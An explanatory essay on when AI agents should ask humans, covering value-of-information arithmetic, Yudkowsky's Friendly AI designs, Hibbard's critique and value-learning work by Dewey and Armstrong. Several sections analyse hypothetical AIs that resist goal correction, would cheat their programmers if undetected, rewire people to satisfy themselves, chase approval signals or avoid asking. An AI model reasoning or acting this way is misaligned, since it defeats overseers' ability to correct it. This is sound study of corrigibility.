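# Asking humans when uncertain: from early Friendly AI to assistance games

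## What makes a question worth asking

An artificial agent that works for people is often unsure what they want from it. It can act on its best guess, do nothing, or ask. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however capable it becomes. In 2001 he proposed that such an AI should treat its goals as guesses and check the doubtful ones with its programmers. Researchers have since rebuilt that idea several times, first in mathematical models of a human working with a robot and later in chatbots and software agents that take instructions in ordinary language. The theory of when a question is worth asking is older than all of this work. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, and its core takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

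### Three kinds of uncertainty

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "book a flight to London". The assistant may not know whether the early flight still has seats. This is uncertainty about facts, which the assistant should resolve by looking it up, since the traveller probably knows no better. It may also not know how much she will pay or whether she minds a layover, because she did not mention either. An *underspecified request* like hers leaves out something the assistant needs to know to do what the person wants. Even with full instructions and a full timetable, the assistant could still be unsure whether to care only about the traveller's comfort, or also about her employer's money or what she would want if she thought it over. *Value uncertainty* is an agent's uncertainty about what it should be trying to achieve, as opposed to uncertainty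 about facts.

Giving a model more general knowledge does not resolve an underspecified request. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, and the model cannot learn from training data which country this user has in mind. They cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found similar ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. Statisticians usually classify uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this distinction breaks down in conversation, because one follow-up question can resolve an ambiguity that looks irreducible.

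Uncertainty about values affects what an agent does only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study history, since history bears on what it should want. Suppose instead that its values depend on how a coin fell inside a sealed box, and that explosives have since destroyed the coin. Because the agent can never find out how the coin fell, it behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed set of values, an average of the two. For an AI that serves people, the obvious observation is what they say when it asks them.

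In the mathematics all three kinds look alike, as unknowns with probabilities attached. The practical difference lies in where the missing information is.

### Probability, utility and updating

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can on average. The number need not represent money or anything selfish. A *probability* here is a degree of belief, so an assistant that is 70% confident of something gives it a probability of 0.7. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

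An agent choosing under uncertainty needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8 for walking dry without it and 2 for getting wet, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving it is worth 4.4 on average, so the walker should leave it. Deciding whether to ask a human likewise depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be.

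*Bayesian updating* is the rule for changing degrees of belief when evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the simplest case, in which the agent sets the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. Suppose an assistant gives three meetings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then learns that the user does not mean the last. The other two become 0.625 and 0.375. When evidence favours one possibility without ruling out the others, the agent multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales. If two meetings start out equally probable, and the user's wording is more likely for one than the other by a ratio of 7 to 3, the assistant ends up at 70% and 30%.

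### The Tuesday meeting

A manager tells an assistant to cancel "the Tuesday meeting", and her calendar shows two. Cancelling the right one is worth 10 to her, cancelling the wrong one is worth −20, and answering a question is worth −2, for the time and irritation. The assistant is 70% confident that she means the budget meeting. If it guesses, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks, she names the meeting, the assistant cancels it, and the value is 10 − 2 = 8, so it should ask.

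The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before acting. In the calculation Dong and colleagues lay out, the agent works out the best action for each answer it might get. It then averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of acting now. For the meeting this gives 10 − 1 = 9. A question is worth asking if the value of the information exceeds the burden of being asked, so the assistant should still ask if that burden on the manager is 8, and should guess if it is 10.

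The result depends on how confident the assistant is in the likelier meeting:

| Confidence | Value of guessing | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 8 |
| 70% | 1 | 8 |
| 90% | 7 | 8 |
| 93.3% | 8 | 8 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 8 |

Guessing with confidence p is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20. This equals 8, the value of asking, when p is 28/30, or about 93%. Above that confidence, guessing is better than asking. The answer itself is worth 30 × (1 − p), which is the chance of a mistake times the difference in value between the right result and the wrong one. Decision theorists call this expected regret.

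How confident the assistant should be before it stops asking depends on the stakes. If a wrong cancellation counts as −200, because a client has already flown in, the assistant should keep asking until it is 99% confident. If a wrong cancellation does no harm and counts as 0, 80% is enough. A common shortcut, in which an assistant asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this shortcut on a mixture of animal guessing, where a correct answer earned 1, and medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. When the penalty for asking was small, an agent that estimated the value of each question scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold.

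A system can also do nothing. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Its designers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Based on its estimate, LookOut left the user alone, asked, or filled in an appointment. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability. The lines cross at two thresholds, and asking is best between them. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing help does more harm. In the meeting example, if leaving the calendar alone counts as 0, guessing is better than that only above 67% confidence,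 and asking is better than both up to 93%.

People seem to behave roughly in this way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 participants imagined scenes, such as a friend in a kitchen saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" with one, two or three closed cabinets in view. Participants rated how likely they would be to ask a clarifying question on a scale of 0 to 100. Their ratings were about 20 points higher when the scene was ambiguous, and 4 or 5 points higher when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Adding a third possible reading to the first two had no detectable effect on asking, but it made people less willing to act straight away. This looks a little cruder than the formula, and closer to "if unsure, ask". The ratings measure what people think they would do, which may differ from what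 they actually do.

The same arithmetic can be used to rank questions. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a problem about a company that is bidding for a contract and knows neither its own costs nor its rivals' lowest bid. Its expected profit is 27/96 of a unit. Learning its exact costs before bidding would add an average of 1/96, and learning the lowest rival bid would add an average of 27/96. In 7 cases out of 32, however, knowing its costs would lead the company to make a bid that leaves it worse off than if it hadn't known them.

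Many designers have instead built AI assistants to ask the question that removes the most uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that such a question can remove a lot of uncertainty that has no bearing on the task. Asking the manager why she is cancelling might reveal a lot about her week and still leave the probabilities for the two meetings at 70% and 30%.

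### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The example illustrates a general theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a short 1967 note, though according to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, L. J. Savage had proved a form of it in 1954 and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s. The theorem holds because someone who waits for the information can pick the best act for each answer, instead of a single act to cover every case, and can always fall back on the original choice. However, the theorem rests on assumptions, and the meeting example adds some of its own. The later history of AIs that ask is largely a series of cases in which one of these conditions fails.

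A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the condition slightly more broadly, saying that a question has no positive information value if its answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it has permission to do, nor the value of its later actions. Permission matters because an assistant that is sure which meeting the manager means may still lack her consent to cancel it. But if an agent is certain of its goals, and those goals give no weight to consent, nothing people tell it about what they want will change what it does.

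The person has to know the answer and give it truthfully. If the manager mixes up the two meetings one time in ten, and the assistant does as she says, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 5 instead of 8. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may not know the information missing from a request either. A traveller may have no price limit in mind until she sees the fares.

Asking must also not change the thing being asked about. Skyrms illustrates this failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to light the match, he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. The wording of a question can similarly bias a person's answer. "You don't mean the budget meeting, do you?" may well get a different reply from "Which meeting do you mean?"

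The burden of asking matters too, and later researchers have tried to measure it. The example also assumes that a wrong cancellation is final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues drop that assumption, and their assistant compares asking first with acting first and being corrected afterwards. Suppose the manager can say "no, the other one", and that having to fix the mistake reduces the value to her from 10 to 7. A guess at 70% confidence is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, which is more than asking is worth. The original calculation still applies to actions that nobody can undo.

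The agent's confidence has to be accurate as well. An assistant that is 98% sure but right only 70% of the time will guess, and get 1 on average when it could have had 8. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence as a recurring problem in agents built on language models. The agent must also use the answer sensibly. Skyrms mentions the compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst available act.

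Finally, the asker must have the same goals as the person it asks. The 10 and the −20 were the manager's values, and the assistant used them as its own. Good's theorem holds for any utility function the asker has, so it doesn't guarantee that the person who answers will benefit. A car salesman who asks about a customer's budget gains from an honest reply, but the customer may pay more as a result. An assistant that earned a point for every meeting it cancelled, rightly or wrongly, would cancel both meetings without asking.

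## Friendly AI, 2001 to 2004: checking with the programmers

Yudkowsky (2001) set out his proposal in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work published that June by the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes no experiments and no working program. Yudkowsky was planning for an AI that could rewrite its own code and might become far more intelligent than people. He therefore ruled out safeguards that would fail once the AI became capable or informed enough to get around them. He also assumed that nobody could control such an AI by force, so programmers could correct its goals only if it wanted them to.

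Yudkowsky called any goal the AI pursues for its own sake a *supergoal*. A *subgoal* is one it pursues only because it expects the subgoal to lead to a supergoal. In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and the AI pursues everything else, including greater intelligence, only as a means to Friendliness.

A young AI would know little about what Friendliness is or what leads to it, so the programmers would have to tell it, using statements Yudkowsky called *programmer affirmations*. For example, they might type in that curiosity leads to discoveries, long before the AI could see this for itself. They could also tell it how much failure to expect. If they said that curiosity brings a huge benefit but only about once in a thousand tries, and the AI started out 98% confident in this, its confidence would fall to 90% only after 1,694 failures in a row. Once its own experience had confirmed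 the statement, the AI would no longer need to rely on the programmers for it.

The AI treats a typed sentence as evidence, just as it does a camera image. It can wait for such evidence or go and get it. Yudkowsky wrote, almost as an aside, that a more direct way to clarify a concept is to "seek out ambiguities and question the programmers about them". It is harder to give an AI a reason to ask and to care about the answer.

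### "Love thy mommy and daddy"

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with four imaginary conversations. In each one, a programmer tells an AI "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

In the opening conversation, the AI's goals are fixed. The programmer protests that he meant something else and tells it to revise them. The AI correctly replies that revising its goals would make the universe less likely to fill up with copies of him, and it keeps pursuing them. It can see that he meant something else by "love", but its goals give it no reason to act on that.

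As a patch, Yudkowsky then adds a higher goal of keeping the programmer satisfied with the AI's goals. This AI gives up on the copies as soon as the programmer objects. But it then works out that rewiring his brain would satisfy him much more, and that converting whole galaxies into satisfied brains would be better still. When he objects to that too, the AI agrees that he is unhappy with the plan but replies that the rewiring will soon make him satisfied.

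For the third conversation, Yudkowsky rebuilds the goal system. The AI now assumes its goals are whatever a sane version of the programmer wants them to be, and treats the programmer's words as usually good evidence of that. If the programmer changes his mind, he has probably learned something, so his newer statement is more likely to be right. The AI accepts the correction at once, but it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking.

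Only the last AI asks the programmer first. Yudkowsky has given it a fuller version of *external reference semantics*, his name for a design in which an AI's goals are correctable hypotheses about something outside it. It also has some ethical injunctions, which are standing rules against rare but disastrous mistakes, and has practised on imagined crises. It still thinks it should probably make the copies. But it remembers getting its goals wrong before, and it checks because a ten-second delay would do far less harm than accidentally obliterating the Midwest. The programmer says "Jeepers, no!", and the AI strengthens the habits that led it to check.

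The calculation is the same as for the Tuesday meeting, but the stakes are higher. If the delay counts as a loss of 1 and destroying the Midwest as a loss of a million, asking is better until the AI is 99.9999% sure. Accepting correction and seeking it are separate abilities. The AI that destroyed the Midwest was willing to accept correction but had no habit of seeking it before acting.

### Why a certain AI resists correction

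Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. The programmers want to delete G3. The AI expects its future self to fulfil all three goals if it stops them, but only G1 and G2 if it lets them go ahead, because its future self would no longer pursue G3. So it stops them. It needs no survival instinct or resentment of the programmers to reach this conclusion, because it judges the change by the goals it has now. Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that the AI may still have a reason to comply if the programmers threaten to destroy it unless it changes its goals, though it would do better to cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

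An AI has no such attachment to its subgoals. Yudkowsky describes one that wants to make a loud noise. It has watched a thunderstorm through a camera and is 80% confident that flashes of light cause noise, so it flashes its monitor. No noise follows, and its confidence drops to 17%. After a second silent flash, its confidence is about 1%, and it gives up the plan because it wanted the flashes only for the noise. It would have agreed in advance to drop the plan if the evidence went against it.

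External reference semantics extends this attitude to the supergoals. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as its best current account of something it doesn't fully know, and it treats a correction from the programmers as information about that thing.

Whether the AI cheats and whether it accepts corrections depend on what it takes its goal to be. If it aims to satisfy whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by storing an easier description there. If it aims to satisfy its current description, it won't make this swap, because a future with a different description doesn't fit the current one. It will also resist the programmers' improvements for the same reason. If it aims at what the description is meant to capture, it has reason to refuse the easier description and accept the improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to the colour of the sky. An AI can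 edit its concept of the sky from blue to green, but it should understand that the edit doesn't change the sky.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. The plan then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly, under the simplifying assumption that it fails whenever the description is wrong. In most choices, doubt about the description doesn't change which option is best, because it lowers every option's chance by the same factor. A plan that is 90% likely to fit still beats one that is 80% likely to fit, by 81% to 72%. The doubt matters when an option affects what the AI will learn. If the AI locks the programmers out, it has to keep using a description that has a 10% chance of being wrong.

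The AI can aim to fill this gap without knowing what is missing. In Yudkowsky's example, Friendliness is either X or Y. Whichever it is, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't.

The 50% applies to an AI that has no idea which possibility is right. Suppose instead that it is 90% sure of X, and that the programmers give the right answer nine times out of ten. If they say "Y", the AI should then consider X and Y equally likely. No answer could give it a good reason to switch, so asking would not improve its decision. The argument for asking therefore depends on the programmers knowing more than the AI does. Researchers later proved that uncertainty favours deference in simple models, but critics have objected that the uncertainty disappears as the AI learns.

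In Yudkowsky's fullest worked example the programmers know a great deal more. The AI thinks some action X is 90% likely to be Friendly, and it imagines 100,000 possible worlds:

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| AI's belief that X is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.1% | 95.24% |

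A single typed sentence from the programmers can lower the AI's confidence that an action is Friendly from 90% to 9 in 9,009, or about 0.1%. The drop is this large because the AI expects the programmers to condemn a Friendly action only once in 10,000 times. If it expected them to condemn 5% of Friendly actions, the same sentence would lower its confidence only to 33%. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers in a parallel example, though he chose the proportions deliberately.

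Silence from the programmers raises the AI's belief that something is Friendly from 90% to 95.24%, because they are more likely to remark on something unFriendly than on something Friendly. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence. The calculation assumes that the programmers are watching. If they have all gone home, silence is equally likely whether the thing is Friendly or not, and the AI should stay at 90%.

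The table also helps to explain why an AI should ask instead of waiting for comments. If it does X regardless of what the programmers say, it is wrong in 10,000 of the 100,000 worlds. If it listens and then acts on whatever seems more likely, it is wrong in 1,009. In 900 of those 1,009 worlds, X is unFriendly but the programmers say nothing, and a question would give them an occasion to speak.

### The limits Yudkowsky saw

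Attaching probabilities to an AI's goals is not enough to make it ask for the right reasons. Yudkowsky warned that unless the designers are very careful, the goals will turn into proxies for whatever signals adjust them. Suppose the AI raises the probability of a goal whenever someone types "You have been Friendly". If it treats the sentence as evidence of what the programmers think, it gains nothing by typing the praise itself. But if the sentence directly sets the probability, the AI may end up pursuing the sentence. This is much the same failure as the one in which the AI planned to rewire the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky wrote, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one". Probably no one could tell the two systems apart by their behaviour while the AI was still too weak to produce the praise itself.

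The AI's reasons for trusting the programmers also come from the programmers, who type in the statement that programmers know about Friendliness. Yudkowsky accepted that this is circular but didn't think it fatal, because the AI can test how reliable the programmers are. If they have given 100 statements a probability of 95% each, about 95 should turn out to be true. This works well for statements about curiosity or gravity, but it is less clear how the AI would score statements about what is Friendly, because the programmers are its main source on the subject.

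The circularity also limits how much the AI can trust its programmers. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are too biased for any of their stated confidences to be reliable. They can't change its mind by reassuring it, because biased programmers would offer the same reassurances. The AI then can't be more than 99.8% confident in anything they tell it, unless it finds independent grounds for trusting them. Writing the trust into the source code doesn't help either, since the AI will eventually realise that the programmers wrote the code.

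Exaggeration backfires for a similar reason. If the programmers call things 99% certain and one in five turns out wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%". Yudkowsky thought frank alarm would work better. A programmer who says "I really, really don't think you should do this!" is giving the AI useful information, as long as she doesn't say it about everything.

A deliberate lie does the most damage. An honest mistake on one subject gives the AI little reason to doubt the programmers on others, but someone who lies about one thing may also lie about how to detect lies. An AI that catches its programmers lying about something basic has reason to doubt everything they have told it, including every line of its source code. Yudkowsky called this a philosophical crisis. In the meeting example, a wrong answer spoiled one cancellation. Here, one lie can reduce the value of every other answer,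 including those the AI has already acted on, so the condition that people answer truthfully is stricter.

### Letting the AI correct its programmers

Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. Such an AI can't just believe whatever its programmers type, because even honest programmers can be wrong.

He found the beginnings of an answer in an imaginary AI that runs a city's traffic. The programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get thousands of vehicles to their destinations at 40 miles per hour. Before anyone mentions vehicle 4,145, the AI will probably expect the same instruction for that one. If a programmer then says, with a stated confidence of 0.001%, that vehicle 4,145 should go at 39, the AI will still think 40 more likely. It has begun to predict what the programmers will say and, in a very small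 way, to discount their actual statements.

*Shaper/anchor semantics* turns this into a method. A shaper is anything that influences a person's moral judgements, such as a belief in equality or the expectation that an exception needs a reason. The AI tries to learn the shapers along with the judgements. If a programmer calls something moral because of a sound principle combined with a factual mistake, the AI can keep the principle, correct the mistake and reach a different conclusion. An anchor marks a judgement whose reasons the programmers can't fully state. If someone says a plan is a bad idea but isn't sure why, the AI assumes there may be a good reason and looks for it, perhaps by asking her questions. If she gives a reason that later turns out to be wrong, the AI doesn't immediately drop the judgement.

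*Causal validity semantics* applies the same approach to the AI's own design. The AI sees itself as the result of a chain of causes that runs back to what the programmers intended, and it looks for errors in that chain. It would start with typing errors. For example, when a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI would learn that what she typed can differ from what she meant. Later it would learn to spot errors in her thinking, and eventually errors in the design as a whole. In principle, the programmers could tell it that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and it would rewrite itself accordingly.

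A later instruction usually replaces an earlier one, because the programmer has probably noticed a mistake. But Yudkowsky thought that if a small remark would overturn much of what she had said before, the AI should doubt it and "fire back a query before going on".

An AI that can correct its programmers can also overrule them when they are right. As a precaution, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold its conclusions about the programmers' deeper principles tentatively and check them with the programmers. He wanted its values to rest ultimately on what humans have in common, not on the personality of whoever built it. He concluded, very tentatively, that an AI with the whole structure and enough knowledge of Friendliness could handle any moral problem that a human could.

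### Hibbard's critique

This design depends heavily on the programmers, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out that they would have employers. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute), argued that the corporations and governments that owned the largest AIs would choose those AIs' values. A corporation would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. The Institute's guidelines relied on terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without giving a rigorous standard for them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. An AI could apply Yudkowsky's full definition of Friendliness only after it had studied most of humanity and become superintelligent, and until then the programmers would decide what it learned to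 value. Hibbard also thought that Bayesian reasoning was too narrow a basis for a theory of intelligence. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He conceded the point about definitions, calling his theory "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished version would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He didn't think a young Friendly AI should act in the real world at all. If it had to, he thought it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because at that stage it would be unlikely to understand either morality or the world better than the programmer.

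He argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger is that someone will get the definitions wrong and build an AI that doesn't do what they expected. He thought people who wanted an AI to make them rich or powerful would lack the understanding to control it, while anyone who had that understanding could find fair terms with everyone else.

Yudkowsky's case against Hibbard depends on this last claim, but he offered little support for it. If a company can build an AI that reliably defers to its owners without first solving the deep problems of morality, then Hibbard's worry stands, because improving the AI's ability to ask questions would help it serve whoever answers them.

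Hibbard (2003), replying under the same subject line, thought Yudkowsky was trying to control how the AI reflects on its goals, and argued for getting its initial values right instead. He proposed starting with simple measures of human happiness, which the AI would elaborate as it learned, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. The people teaching it would have to pass the kind of screening used for those who control major weapons. They would guide the AI mainly by being visibly happy or unhappy, and less by answering its questions.

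Later that month Yudkowsky objected, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, that an AI trained on happy faces, voices and gestures could satisfy its goal with "quintillions" of microscopic mannequins. The AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, answered that this assumes a superintelligence that is worse than ordinary people at telling humans from dolls. That doesn't seem to meet the objection, because an AI might know the difference and still have learned to want the expressions instead of the happiness. Hibbard's proposal has the same problem that Yudkowsky had found with probabilistic goals, in which the AI pursues the signal instead of what the signal was meant to indicate.

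### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described what he had been trying to do in 2001. He had realised that an AI with a fixed utility function wouldn't let anyone tamper with it, and he had wanted an AI that people could correct and that would stay correctable as it rewrote itself. He wrote that he hadn't got the theory right on the first try, "not even close". In the 2004 paper, he left the engineering aside and asked what the AI should be trying to do.

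Yudkowsky begins with the example of a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond he wants. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his *decision*. Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because the diamond is there. A helper who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him.

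Asking "Which box do you want?" would not solve this, because Fred would give an honest, confident and unhelpful answer. In this case the helper can easily resolve the problem by asking whether he wants box A itself or the diamond, or by opening both boxes and letting him look.

Yudkowsky's next case has no such solution. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Teaching him enough to answer would take years, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. Yet he already has relevant wishes. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

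Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agree. He called the result our *coherent extrapolated volition*. Instead of learning about Friendliness from its programmers, as in 2001, the AI would build a model of everybody, and the programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to the person they are today. For example, Fred's preference for box B is a very short distance from him, while his preferences about computer code are a long distance away.

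The 2004 design keeps some of the earlier checking. If a young AI finds that humanity's wishes are too unpredictable or too contradictory to extrapolate, it "does not guess". It leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, and so could not explain to the AI what it had got wrong, as people could in the 2001 design. The programmers could switch the AI off at any time before the final decision to let it run, but they were not to steer it, since that would amount to taking over the world. After that decision, they would have no special role.

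Hibbard thought the new theory was an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words like "valid" and "good", but he doubted that the predictions would ever converge on a single volition. He also wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to him to be computing a final answer in advance. Yudkowsky did intend the system to respond to people's objections. "If we scream, the rules change", he wrote, and if the AI could predict that people would scream later, it should change the rules now. This still relies on the AI predicting objections correctly, which is harder than hearing them when people make them.

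Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too inclined to interfere. For a very powerful AI, he thought Fred's considered answer should still count for something, but a strong enough prediction that Fred would come to regret it could outweigh it. He did not think a genie would be helping Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous but then granted it when Fred angrily told it to stop talking back and follow orders.

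## Value learning, 2011 to 2016: reasons an AI might avoid asking

Yudkowsky had used prose and worked examples to describe an AI that treats its goals as guesses. A decade later, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey gave a formula for one in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. The paper proposed *value learning*, which covers designs in which an agent uses evidence to work out which utility function it should follow. Dewey offered it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, whatever its designers meant the reward to represent. The formula gives an agent a reason to ask people what they want, but small mistakes in applying it give the agent a reason to avoid asking.

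### Dewey's rule

A value learner considers many candidate utility functions and gives each a probability. In the version that Dewey wrote for the wiki of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, the agent picks the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

`Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(C(u) | w) × u(w)`

Here *e* is the evidence so far, *w* is a possible world, including its future, and *u* is a candidate utility function. C(u) is the claim that *u* is the correct one. The agent scores each world that might follow from the action with every candidate, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct in that world, and adds them up. It then weights each world's total by how likely the world is. For example, an AI that trusts its programmers completely would assign probability 1 to "cake is better than death" in a world where they have said so,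 and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite.

The formula doesn't specify what makes a utility function correct. A function might be correct because humans believe in it, or because it is true in some deeper sense. Dewey's list of unsolved problems also includes how to represent all the candidate functions and how to add up scores from different ones.

The agent has to judge an imagined future by the weights it would hold in that future. *Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper, explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Delivering to the right place is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. Flying to either place without checking is therefore worth 0.5, and checking first is worth 0.9. But if the drone rates its later choice by the values it has now, a delivery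 to either address still looks worth only 0.5, even after checking. Checking then appears to lower the value to 0.4, so the drone picks an address without checking.

### Cake or Death

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the same institute, turned this mistake into a thought experiment named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. *Cake, or death!* (Armstrong, 2012) imagines an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. One candidate utility function gives 1 for each cake and the other gives 1 for each death, and the agent considers them equally likely to be correct. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer will settle the matter.

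| | Asks and hears "cake" | Asks and hears "death" | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does next | 1 cake | 3 deaths | 3 deaths |
| Value by its present, evenly split values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Value by the values it will have by then | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

An agent that doesn't ask causes the three deaths, because their expected value is 1.5 and the single cake's is 0.5. Under Dewey's rule, asking has an expected value of 2, the average of 1 and 3, so the agent should ask. The value of the information is the difference between 2 and 1.5, or 0.5.

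The naive agent uses the middle row instead. It values asking at the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1, and not asking at 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Its designers have made a small error in the formula by replacing P(C(u) | w), the probability that a utility function is correct in a given world, with P(C(u) | e, a), its probability given the evidence so far and the action. Before asking, the agent has no idea which answer it will get, so the second expression equals 0.5 in every world, even the one where the programmer has just said "cake". Armstrong gave the full argument in a 2015 workshop paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, and wrote that this version of the formula was common and the mistake easy to make without noticing.

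Although its designers deliberately made it uncertain, the naive agent resists learning for the same reason that Yudkowsky's AI with three fixed supergoals resisted correction. The same problem can reappear when designers simplify a sound value learner to make it practical. *Value learners & wireheading* describes an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. This agent will want to shorten its lookahead by one step at the next step, because it doesn't want its later self to care about events that it doesn't care about now.

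### An answer the agent can foresee

Fixing the formula doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent uses the corrected formula but has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will stay evenly split, and three deaths will be worth 1.5. So it kills three people without asking.

The agent can also be too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would raise its expected value from 1.5 to 3. It would then give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get someone to say "cake", and Armstrong warned that such a sacrifice could be very painful for people. An agent with these motives might also choose whom to ask.

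This seems to contradict the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, but asking also changes what this agent is asking about, just as Costello's test changed the match. Under the agent's updating rule, cakes become valuable because the programmer says "cake", and an answer that the programmer would give but hasn't given has no effect.

Armstrong's repair borrows a fact about ordinary belief. If someone expects that tomorrow's evidence will leave them, on average, 80% confident of something, they should be 80% confident today. He called the corresponding rule for values *conservation of expected ethics*. For every candidate *u* and every action *a*,

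`E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u))`

In words, no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give any utility function later. The agent can still learn. When it doesn't know what the programmer will say, asking moves the probability of "cake" from 50% to either 0% or 100%, and the average stays at 50%. If it already knows that the answer will be "cake", the average after asking is 100%, so the probability must be 100% before it asks. Three deaths are then worth nothing to the agent whether or not it asks, so it bakes the cake.

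### "The moral option is the hard one"

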